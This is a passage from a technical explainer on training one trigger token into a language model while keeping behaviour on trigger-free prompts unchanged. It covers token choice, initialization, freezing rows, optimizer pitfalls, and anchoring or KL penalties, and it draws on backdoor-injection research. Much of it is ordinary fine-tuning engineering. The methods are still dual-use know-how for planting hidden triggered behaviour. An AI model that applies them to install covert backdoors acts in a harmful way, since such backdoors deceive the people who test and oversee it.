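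MiniMax concludes that the Korean problem probably has another cause, such as training examples that mix Korean and Chinese. The drift is better supported than its effect on language mixing, because it was measured directly in the weights and agrees with the gradient formula.

If a trigger appears only in prompts, the drift of its output row is harmless, since it makes the model less likely to write the trigger. The harm is to other rare tokens, and it can happen in any fine-tuning run that trains the output head on a narrow dataset. A repetition set that covers the whole vocabulary would also teach the model to write the trigger.

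### Training old and new rows together

Developers who add new tokens often let the existing embedding rows train along with them. Agrawal (2026) tested the downsides of this in *Low-Rank Embedding Adaptation for Models with Expanding Vocabularies*, an ICML workshop paper. Agrawal added 2,000 legal or medical tokens to GPT-2 and two Pythia models (410 million and 1.4 billion parameters), then continued training on specialised documents, with LoRA adapters in the layers also trainable.

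When all the rows trained together, perplexity on the existing tokens rose within one or two epochs while perplexity on the new tokens was still falling. Stopping early to protect the existing tokens therefore leaves the new ones undertrained. Agrawal found the same conflict in recommender systems, which have an embedding for each product. Over 20 epochs, ranking quality for old products fell by 13% on one dataset and 16% on another, but kept rising for new products.

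The proposed remedy freezes the old rows and restricts how the new ones can move. Each new row is

e_i = ē_i + u_i·Vᵀ

where ē_i is a fixed starting vector, u_i is a short vector of r numbers for that token, and V is a matrix that all the new tokens share. If r is half the length of a row, each token has half as many numbers of its own to learn, and tokens with few examples benefit from what V has learned from the others.

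Agrawal reports that this approach gave a lower overall perplexity than joint training in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset size. For GPT-2 on 1,000 legal documents, perplexity was nearly the same with joint training (6.40), frozen old rows with ordinary new rows (6.42), and frozen old rows with low-rank new rows (6.39). Only a version that trained everything for one epoch before freezing the old rows did clearly better, at 6.30, so the count of eight depends on taking the best of several variants. With 15,000 documents, joint training was well ahead, at 4.79 against 5.27 for frozen old rows.

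*Low-Rank Embedding Adaptation for Models with Expanding Vocabularies* attributes the gain mainly to freezing and treats low rank mostly as a way to save parameters. The conference abstract gives low rank more credit, reporting that it beat ordinary new rows in eight of nine cases at twofold compression. In the GPT-2 runs, that advantage was at most 0.03 in perplexity.

The low-rank part has no use for a single trigger. A GPT-2 embedding row has 768 numbers. With r = 384, the low-rank version would need 384 numbers for the token plus 294,912 for V, which no other token would share. Freezing the old rows still applies to a single trigger.

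Frozen output rows still compete with the new ones for probability. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model whose developers added vocabulary for Indian languages. They first trained only the new rows of the untied input and output matrices, on about 3 billion tokens. They made 10% of that text English so that the new output rows would keep competing with the old ones on English. They also checked that the frozen rows had stayed bit-for-bit identical.

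## How can a trigger token be trained with fewer side effects?

In an untied model, training only the trigger's input row can't change the output on any prompt without the trigger. The hard part is making sure the software doesn't change any other weights. The guarantee for prompts without the trigger is weaker if the model has tied embeddings, has to write the trigger itself, or has to learn a behaviour too complex for one row, and each of these cases needs extra precautions.

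### Choosing the token

A reserved token is usually the best choice because it already has a row in the embedding matrix, has no ordinary use for training to disrupt, and is very unlikely to be written by the model after pretraining. With a rare token such as "ruptions", training overwrites the old meaning, and ordinary text can set off the behaviour. A newly added token avoids both problems, but it needs its own embedding and output rows, and a badly chosen output row can lower the probability of every other token. Many models have padding rows at the end of their matrices, so a developer can often add a token without enlarging them.

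Adding a new token for the trigger would barely slow the model. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* reports that text generation slowed by 7–9% on laptop and phone processors when Liquid AI enlarged an 8-billion-parameter model's embedding matrix from 65,536 to 128,000 rows. A single added row would cause about a 60,000th of that slowdown.

A new token can change how the tokenizer splits ordinary words. *Vocabulary expansion through optimal initialization* (Linder, 2025) gives the example of adding "stand" to a vocabulary that already contains "standard". If the developer adds "stand" as a special token, without merge rules, the tokenizer splits "standard" into "stand" and "ard". The model then reads a familiar word in two pieces, and a trigger called "stand" would also fire on "standard". A trigger string with unusual punctuation avoids this.

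Before training, it's worth tokenizing a complete prompt in the real conversation format and confirming that the trigger's token ID appears exactly once. Testing the trigger's text alone is unreliable because a neighbouring space or letter can change how the tokenizer splits it. Many tokenizers also convert the typed name of a control token into the token itself, so if the trigger is a reserved token, a user who typed its name would set off the behaviour. Developers can usually switch off this conversion for user text and have the application insert the token ID directly.

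A developer can check that the token is unused by counting it in the fine-tuning data and in a sample of real prompts. Few outsiders can search the pretraining data, so their best evidence about it comes from the two signs Land and Bartolo used in their census, the length of the token's embedding row and whether the row points in the direction that unused tokens share. But how often the token will appear in future prompts matters more than its history. If none of a million real prompts contain it, the true rate is below about three prompts in a million, at 95% confidence.

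### Choosing a starting value

Most comparisons of starting values come from vocabulary expansion, where a single new token represents a word that the tokenizer used to split into pieces. *Token Distillation* compares them across eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model single tokens for common biomedical words, then had it answer medical questions and define the new words. Llama 3.3 70B graded the definitions. Random starting embeddings had the same average and spread as the model's existing embeddings, and all the training runs started from the mean of the embeddings of the word's pieces.

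| New rows | Score on medical questions | Correct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| None (word split as before) | 66.5 | 95.8% |
| Random, untrained | 57.5 | 0.1% |
| Mean of the pieces, untrained | 60.8 | 18.6% |
| Trained to predict text, along with all old rows | 59.8 | 33.3% |
| Trained to predict text, old rows frozen | 63.0 | 59.4% |
| Distilled, old rows frozen | 64.6 | 74.4% |
| Distilled and trained to predict text, old rows frozen | 64.7 | 83.3% |

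Distillation runs the same passage through the frozen model twice, once with the word split into its old pieces and once with the new token. It then adjusts the token's input row to minimise the squared difference between the two runs' hidden states at the positions after the word. This trains the row to have the same effect on later text as the pieces did. With at most 25 short passages per word, the method trained 2,500 tokens in under ten minutes on one GPU.

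The starting value still mattered after distillation. In a smaller comparison of three models, the average score was 64.6 when the new rows started from random values and 66.3 when they started from the mean of the pieces. Much longer training nearly removes the difference. *SambaLingo* (Csaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) added tokens for Hungarian, Arabic and Thai to Llama 2 7B and trained the whole model on 10 billion tokens of text. The losses ended up similar whether the new rows started from either of two kinds of random values, the mean of all rows or the mean of the pieces, although the mean of the pieces got there fastest. Mundra and colleagues also found that simple starting values did about as well as elaborate ones after training on 2.5 billion tokens. A trigger may see only a few thousand examples, so its starting value probably matters more than these two studies suggest.

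A trigger usually has no old pieces to average, which leaves several options:

- **Zeros.** The first few batches set the whole direction of a zero input row. A zero output row has a logit of 0, and Hewitt's GPT-2 experiments showed that this can be the highest logit in the vocabulary. *Token Distillation* suggests zero output rows for tokens that appear only in prompts, for compatibility with existing software. It also mentions leaving such tokens out of the output head altogether, which is safer.
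- **Random numbers.** These are acceptable for an input row if their size matches that of real rows, but they give the model no useful meaning to start from.
- **The mean of all rows.** As an output row, this has a proven limit on the probability it can take. As an input row, it is harmless but vague, and several triggers that start at exactly the mean look identical to the model until training separates them.
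- **A neutral word.** Hewitt and colleagues used "accurate" and "single", and traces of those meanings showed up in the synonyms that Gemma gave for the trained words.

Starting from a real word doesn't keep the vector near real words during training. *Cross Initialization for Face Personalization of Text to Image Models* (2024) reports that in image generators, vectors that start from a word such as "face" or "person" often end far from it in both length and direction. Keeping the vector in the normal range requires constraining it during training, for example by fixing its length as Kim and colleagues did.

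Distillation can also work for a trigger if a written instruction replaces the missing word. Radevski and colleagues trained their behaviour vectors this way. The target then includes the probability of every possible next token, so the vector is less likely to pick up accidental features of a few sample answers. But the trigger is unlikely to do much better than the instruction it imitates.

In an untied model, the output row of a reserved token that the model will only read needs no new starting value.

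### Keeping the other rows still

Liquid AI's experiments show that changing the existing rows can cause serious problems. The company froze the body of its model and trained the tied embedding matrix on text that used the enlarged vocabulary. It trained only the new rows in one version and all the rows in the other.

| Test | Only new rows trained | All rows trained |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 61.3 | 61.3 |
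| MMMLU (multiple choice, many languages) | 39.5 | 42.6 |
| MATH500 (written mathematics) | 49.4 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval+ (written code) | 43.9 | 1.8 |
| MGSM (written mathematics, many languages) | 60.5 | 44.3 |
| Share of answers free of repetition loops | 92% | 19% |

The model could still rank the answer letters in a multiple-choice question but could hardly write code. According to Liquid AI, this probably happened because the old rows matched the frozen body and lost that match when they drifted, though the company didn't test this separately. Fine-tuning for a trigger is far shorter than this run and would move the rows less. But *Token Distillation* found a similar problem on a small scale. When all the rows trained together, the old ones deteriorated, and the models scored lower on medical questions than with untrained rows.

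A common way to protect the other rows is to let the software compute gradients for the whole matrix and then set them to zero everywhere except in the trigger's row. This is called masking, and it isn't enough. At each step AdamW, the usual optimizer for fine-tuning, changes a weight w by

−η·λ·w − η·m / (√v + ε)

Masking the gradient from the start keeps m, its running average, at zero. The weight decay term doesn't depend on the gradient, so it still shrinks the masked rows. With a learning rate η of 0.0005, a decay strength λ of 0.01 and 3,000 steps, every masked row is multiplied by exp(−0.015), a reduction of about 1.5%.

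In a tied model, this also reduces the logits of ordinary tokens by 1.5%. If the top token's logit is 5 higher than the next one's, the gap shrinks to 4.925 and the odds between them fall from 148:1 to 138:1. The change could easily go unnoticed under greedy decoding, because ordinary tokens keep their order when their rows all shrink by the same factor.

The older form of Adam with weight decay shrinks masked rows much faster, because it adds λ·w to the gradient before rescaling. For a masked row, λ·w is the entire gradient, so the rescaling turns it into a nearly full-sized step however small λ is. With the same learning rate, a row with entries of 0.02 would lose most of its length within about 50 steps.

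Momentum can also move a masked row if the row had gradients before the masking began, as when a developer resumes an earlier run with its saved optimizer state. If m keeps 90% of its value at each step, a common setting, the leftover moves can add up to nine times the learning rate for each number in the row. A fresh optimizer avoids this problem because it starts with m at zero.

Weight decay caused a fault of this kind in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators. Lightrun's *Textual Inversion Broken* reproduces the 2022 bug report. The library's Textual Inversion script was meant to train only one new word, so it zeroed the gradients of all the others. A user saved the vector for "alligator", which the training never used, and found that it had changed after the first batch. A maintainer confirmed that weight decay was updating the whole embedding matrix.

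The user tried copying the other rows back after every batch. This seemed to fix the training at first, but the user later reported that the loss still fluctuated, even with all gradients set to zero. Weight decay therefore may not explain everything in the report. The fluctuation may have been normal, because this kind of training adds a random amount of noise to each image and the loss varies with that amount.

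The developer can keep every row except the trigger's fixed by saving the embedding matrix before training and restoring those rows after each optimizer step. This is reliable because it works whatever changed the rows. The saved version has to be a separate copy in memory, since a reference to the live matrix would change along with it. For Gemma-2-2B, the copy takes about 1.2 GB at 16 bits per number. Switching off weight decay for the matrix and starting with a fresh optimizer removes the two known causes of changes to the other rows without a copy, but wouldn't prevent changes from an unknown cause.

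It's cleaner to give the optimizer only the trigger's row of the embedding matrix. Hugging Face's *Trainable Tokens* documents a method for this in PEFT, the company's library for training small parts of a model. The developer lists the token numbers to train, and PEFT leaves the rest of the matrix alone. On Gemma-2-2B, this saves about 4 GiB of memory compared with training the full matrix. That is roughly the expected saving, since the gradients and Adam's two running averages each take as much space as the matrix. According to the documentation, LoRA on the embedding matrix uses a similar amount of memory but might change tokens that the developer wanted to keep. PEFT can also train the listed tokens together with LoRA in the layers, but then the model's outputs can change even when the trigger is absent.

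The *FusionEmbedding* layer in torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, freezes the original embeddings and looks up any token number beyond the original vocabulary in a second, much smaller matrix. Weight decay on the small matrix therefore can't change the original embeddings. The layer handles only input, so the model can't output a new token unless the developer also extends the output head. A reserved token would need a new number to use this design, because its existing number belongs to the frozen matrix.

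### Containing the output side of a tied model

With tied embeddings, the trigger's logit can still change on clean prompts even if its row is perfectly isolated. If the model only has to read the trigger, the simplest remedy is to set its logit to minus infinity so that the model never outputs it, as Hewitt and colleagues did. This uses no extra memory, but the setting is in the program that generates text rather than in the weights, so the protection is lost if someone else loads the model without it.

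Barring the token from the output during training also helps. Its softmax probability is then zero, so the output-side gradient p_t·h is also zero, and the embedding row shared by input and output is updated only through the token's use as an input. Otherwise, training also updates the row to make the token less likely as an output, which may interfere with the model's ability to read it.

Separating the row's input and output uses builds the protection into the model. The program can store the trained input vector on its own and leave the shared matrix unchanged. For Gemma-2-2B, this adds 2,304 numbers, or less than 5 kB, but the software needs a special rule for looking up that token. Untying the whole model works with more standard software but adds a second matrix of 590 million numbers, or about 1.2 GB at 16 bits.

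Adapter software can separate the input and output matrices without the developer noticing. For example, it might train a copy of the input matrix while the output head still uses the original. Tests during training would then show unchanged clean outputs, as in an untied model. But if the saved settings still describe the model as tied, the loading software may later use one matrix for both input and output. Keeping the trained matrix would give the trigger an untested output row, while keeping the original would stop the trigger from working. Hugging Face's page on trainable tokens doesn't cover tied output heads, so a developer should check how the installed version behaves.

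Freezing the output head is a mistake when the model is supposed to write the trigger. The loss may still fall because the other tokens in the answer become more likely, but the trigger's probability can rise only through changes in the hidden state.

If a tied model must write the trigger, training needs examples in which other tokens are correct. *Token Distillation* shows how much this can help. With distillation alone, Llama 3.2 3B generated one new token endlessly and gave no correct definitions. Adding ordinary next-token prediction raised its share of correct definitions to 69.1%, and rescaling that loss to the same size as the distillation loss raised it to 79.5%. The rescaling helped because the next-token loss is usually larger and otherwise dominates training.

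### Holding clean behaviour in place

When training also changes an adapter or the whole model, the developer has to preserve the model's behavior on clean prompts. The simplest method is to mix clean prompts into the training data. Where possible, the original model should write the answers to them, because training on answers from another source would change how the model responds.

The mixture also has to be broad. After training the new rows, Liquid AI trained its whole model on 400 billion tokens. In a test, the model scored 27.0 on MATH500 after training on mostly English text, compared with 61.8 after training on a balanced multilingual mixture, even though MATH500 is in English. MMLU scores hardly differed, at 64.9 and 64.7. Clean data in one language may therefore not preserve all of the model's abilities in that language.

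A penalty can protect clean behaviour more directly by comparing the model with its original version during training. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, call their version logit anchoring. If s_i is the original logit for token i on a clean input and s'_i is the current one, the penalty is

L_anchor = Σ_i (s'_i − s_i)²

The total loss is a weighted average of the ordinary training loss, with weight 1/(1 + λ), and this penalty, with weight λ/(1 + λ). A larger λ therefore constrains the model more.

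Zhang and colleagues prove that for small changes, the KL divergence on clean inputs is at most about half of the penalty. The divergence is approximately half the variance of s'_i − s_i, with each token weighted by its original probability. This variance can't exceed the weighted average of the squared differences, which can't exceed their unweighted sum, the penalty.

They tested the method on image classifiers and BERT models that classify film reviews. They report that the penalty kept behaviour on clean data closer to the original model's, especially when compared input by input. The film-review models had only two possible answers, whereas the developer of a language model has to keep more than 100,000 logits from changing.

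A less direct alternative is to penalise changes to the weights. In an image classifier trained with 640 pictures, this raised the consistency score only from 0.697 to 0.729, while the trigger's success rate fell from 97.6% to 93.5%. This fits the earlier finding that how far the weights move is a poor predictor of side effects.

For a language model, a KL penalty is usually better than logit anchoring because it avoids two problems. Logit anchoring penalises a change in the logit of a token with a probability of one in a billion as much as the same change in the logit of the most likely token. It also penalises adding the same number to every logit, which changes no probabilities.

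A tied model in which only the trigger's row changes may be an exception. On clean prompts, only the trigger's logit can change, so the anchoring penalty reduces to the square of that change, (h·δ)², where δ is the change in the row. Suppose the trigger's probability starts at one in a billion and its logit rises by 16. The KL divergence is only 0.009 nats, but the anchoring penalty is 256. The penalty therefore becomes large long before the token becomes likely.

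In the small model with two-number hidden states, the clean prompt had h = (2, 1), and the change δ = (1, 4) raised the trigger's logit by 6, so its penalty is 6² = 36. A change of (1, −2) has no penalty because it is at right angles to h. Real rows have thousands of numbers, so there should be many directions the model can use that hardly affect the token's score on clean prompts. This follows from the formula but still needs to be tested by experiment.

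Both penalties require the original model's logits. With a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, storing the logits at 16 bits each takes about 0.4 MB per position, or 200 GB for half a million positions. Running the original model alongside the new one avoids the storage but takes more compute. If the training changes only a PEFT adapter, switching the adapter off restores the original model's output, so one copy of the weights is enough.

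In an untied model where only the input row trains, these penalties are always zero on clean prompts, so they have no effect there. KL divergence can still help with prompts that contain the new token. Linder added 800 programming terms to DeepSeek Coder 7B, an untied model, and trained their input rows so that the model would make the same predictions as with the old, longer tokenization. Positions in the two versions of a text don't line up, so the method compares predictions only at matching positions. It also leaves the new tokens out of the softmax.

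After this step, Linder trained the full embedding matrices and then LoRA adapters in every layer, and tested the models on 1,951 coding problems.

| Start of the new rows | Training of the new input rows | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No new tokens (original model) | None | 508 |
| Mean of the pieces | KL divergence | 556 |
| Mean of the pieces | Next-token prediction | 461 |
| Random | KL divergence | 443 |
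| Random | Next-token prediction | 487 |

KL training did best when it started from the mean but worst when it started from random rows, so the method depended heavily on a good starting point. Linder describes the gain over the original model as statistically significant, but the thesis's own test gives p = 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. KL training's advantage also disappeared when Linder trained all the layers instead of using LoRA, and the models trained with KL divergence and with next-token prediction each solved 486 problems.

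The KL target did not teach the model how to continue after writing a new token. Before the later training, the model with KL-trained rows was asked for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers and named it "fibonaccionacci", apparently because it wrote the new token for the whole word and then continued as if it had written only the first piece. The model trained on next-token prediction got the name right. This weakness doesn't matter for a trigger that appears only in prompts, but a model that has to write the trigger also needs practice in continuing after it.

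### Comparing the model before and after

A short test can catch most of these faults, provided the developer saves the original model's results before training starts.

1. Choose a fixed set of clean prompts that includes several languages, code and long conversations. Record the original model's logits and answers, and run it twice to see how much rounding changes them.
2. After training, save the model and reload it in the software that will serve it. Confirm that only the intended weights have changed and that the trigger's input and output rows both have the expected values.
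3. Compare the logits on the clean prompts. If only the trigger's row was trained, they should all match in an untied model with an unchanged output row, and all but the trigger's should match in a tied one. Record the trigger's probability at every position.
4. Have both models write long answers to the clean prompts. Count stray triggers, unprompted instances of the trained behaviour and repetition loops. Multiple-choice tests can't replace this step, since Liquid AI's damaged model passed them.
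5. Put the trigger at the start, middle and end of prompts, in quotations and in earlier messages, and try typed imitations of its name. Compare the answers with those that the original model gives to a written instruction for the same behaviour, to see whether the trigger makes anything else worse.

The weight comparison should come before the tests of behaviour because it takes minutes and can explain later failures. If a row that should have stayed frozen has changed, it's better to fix the training software and start again than to judge whether the model's answers are good enough.
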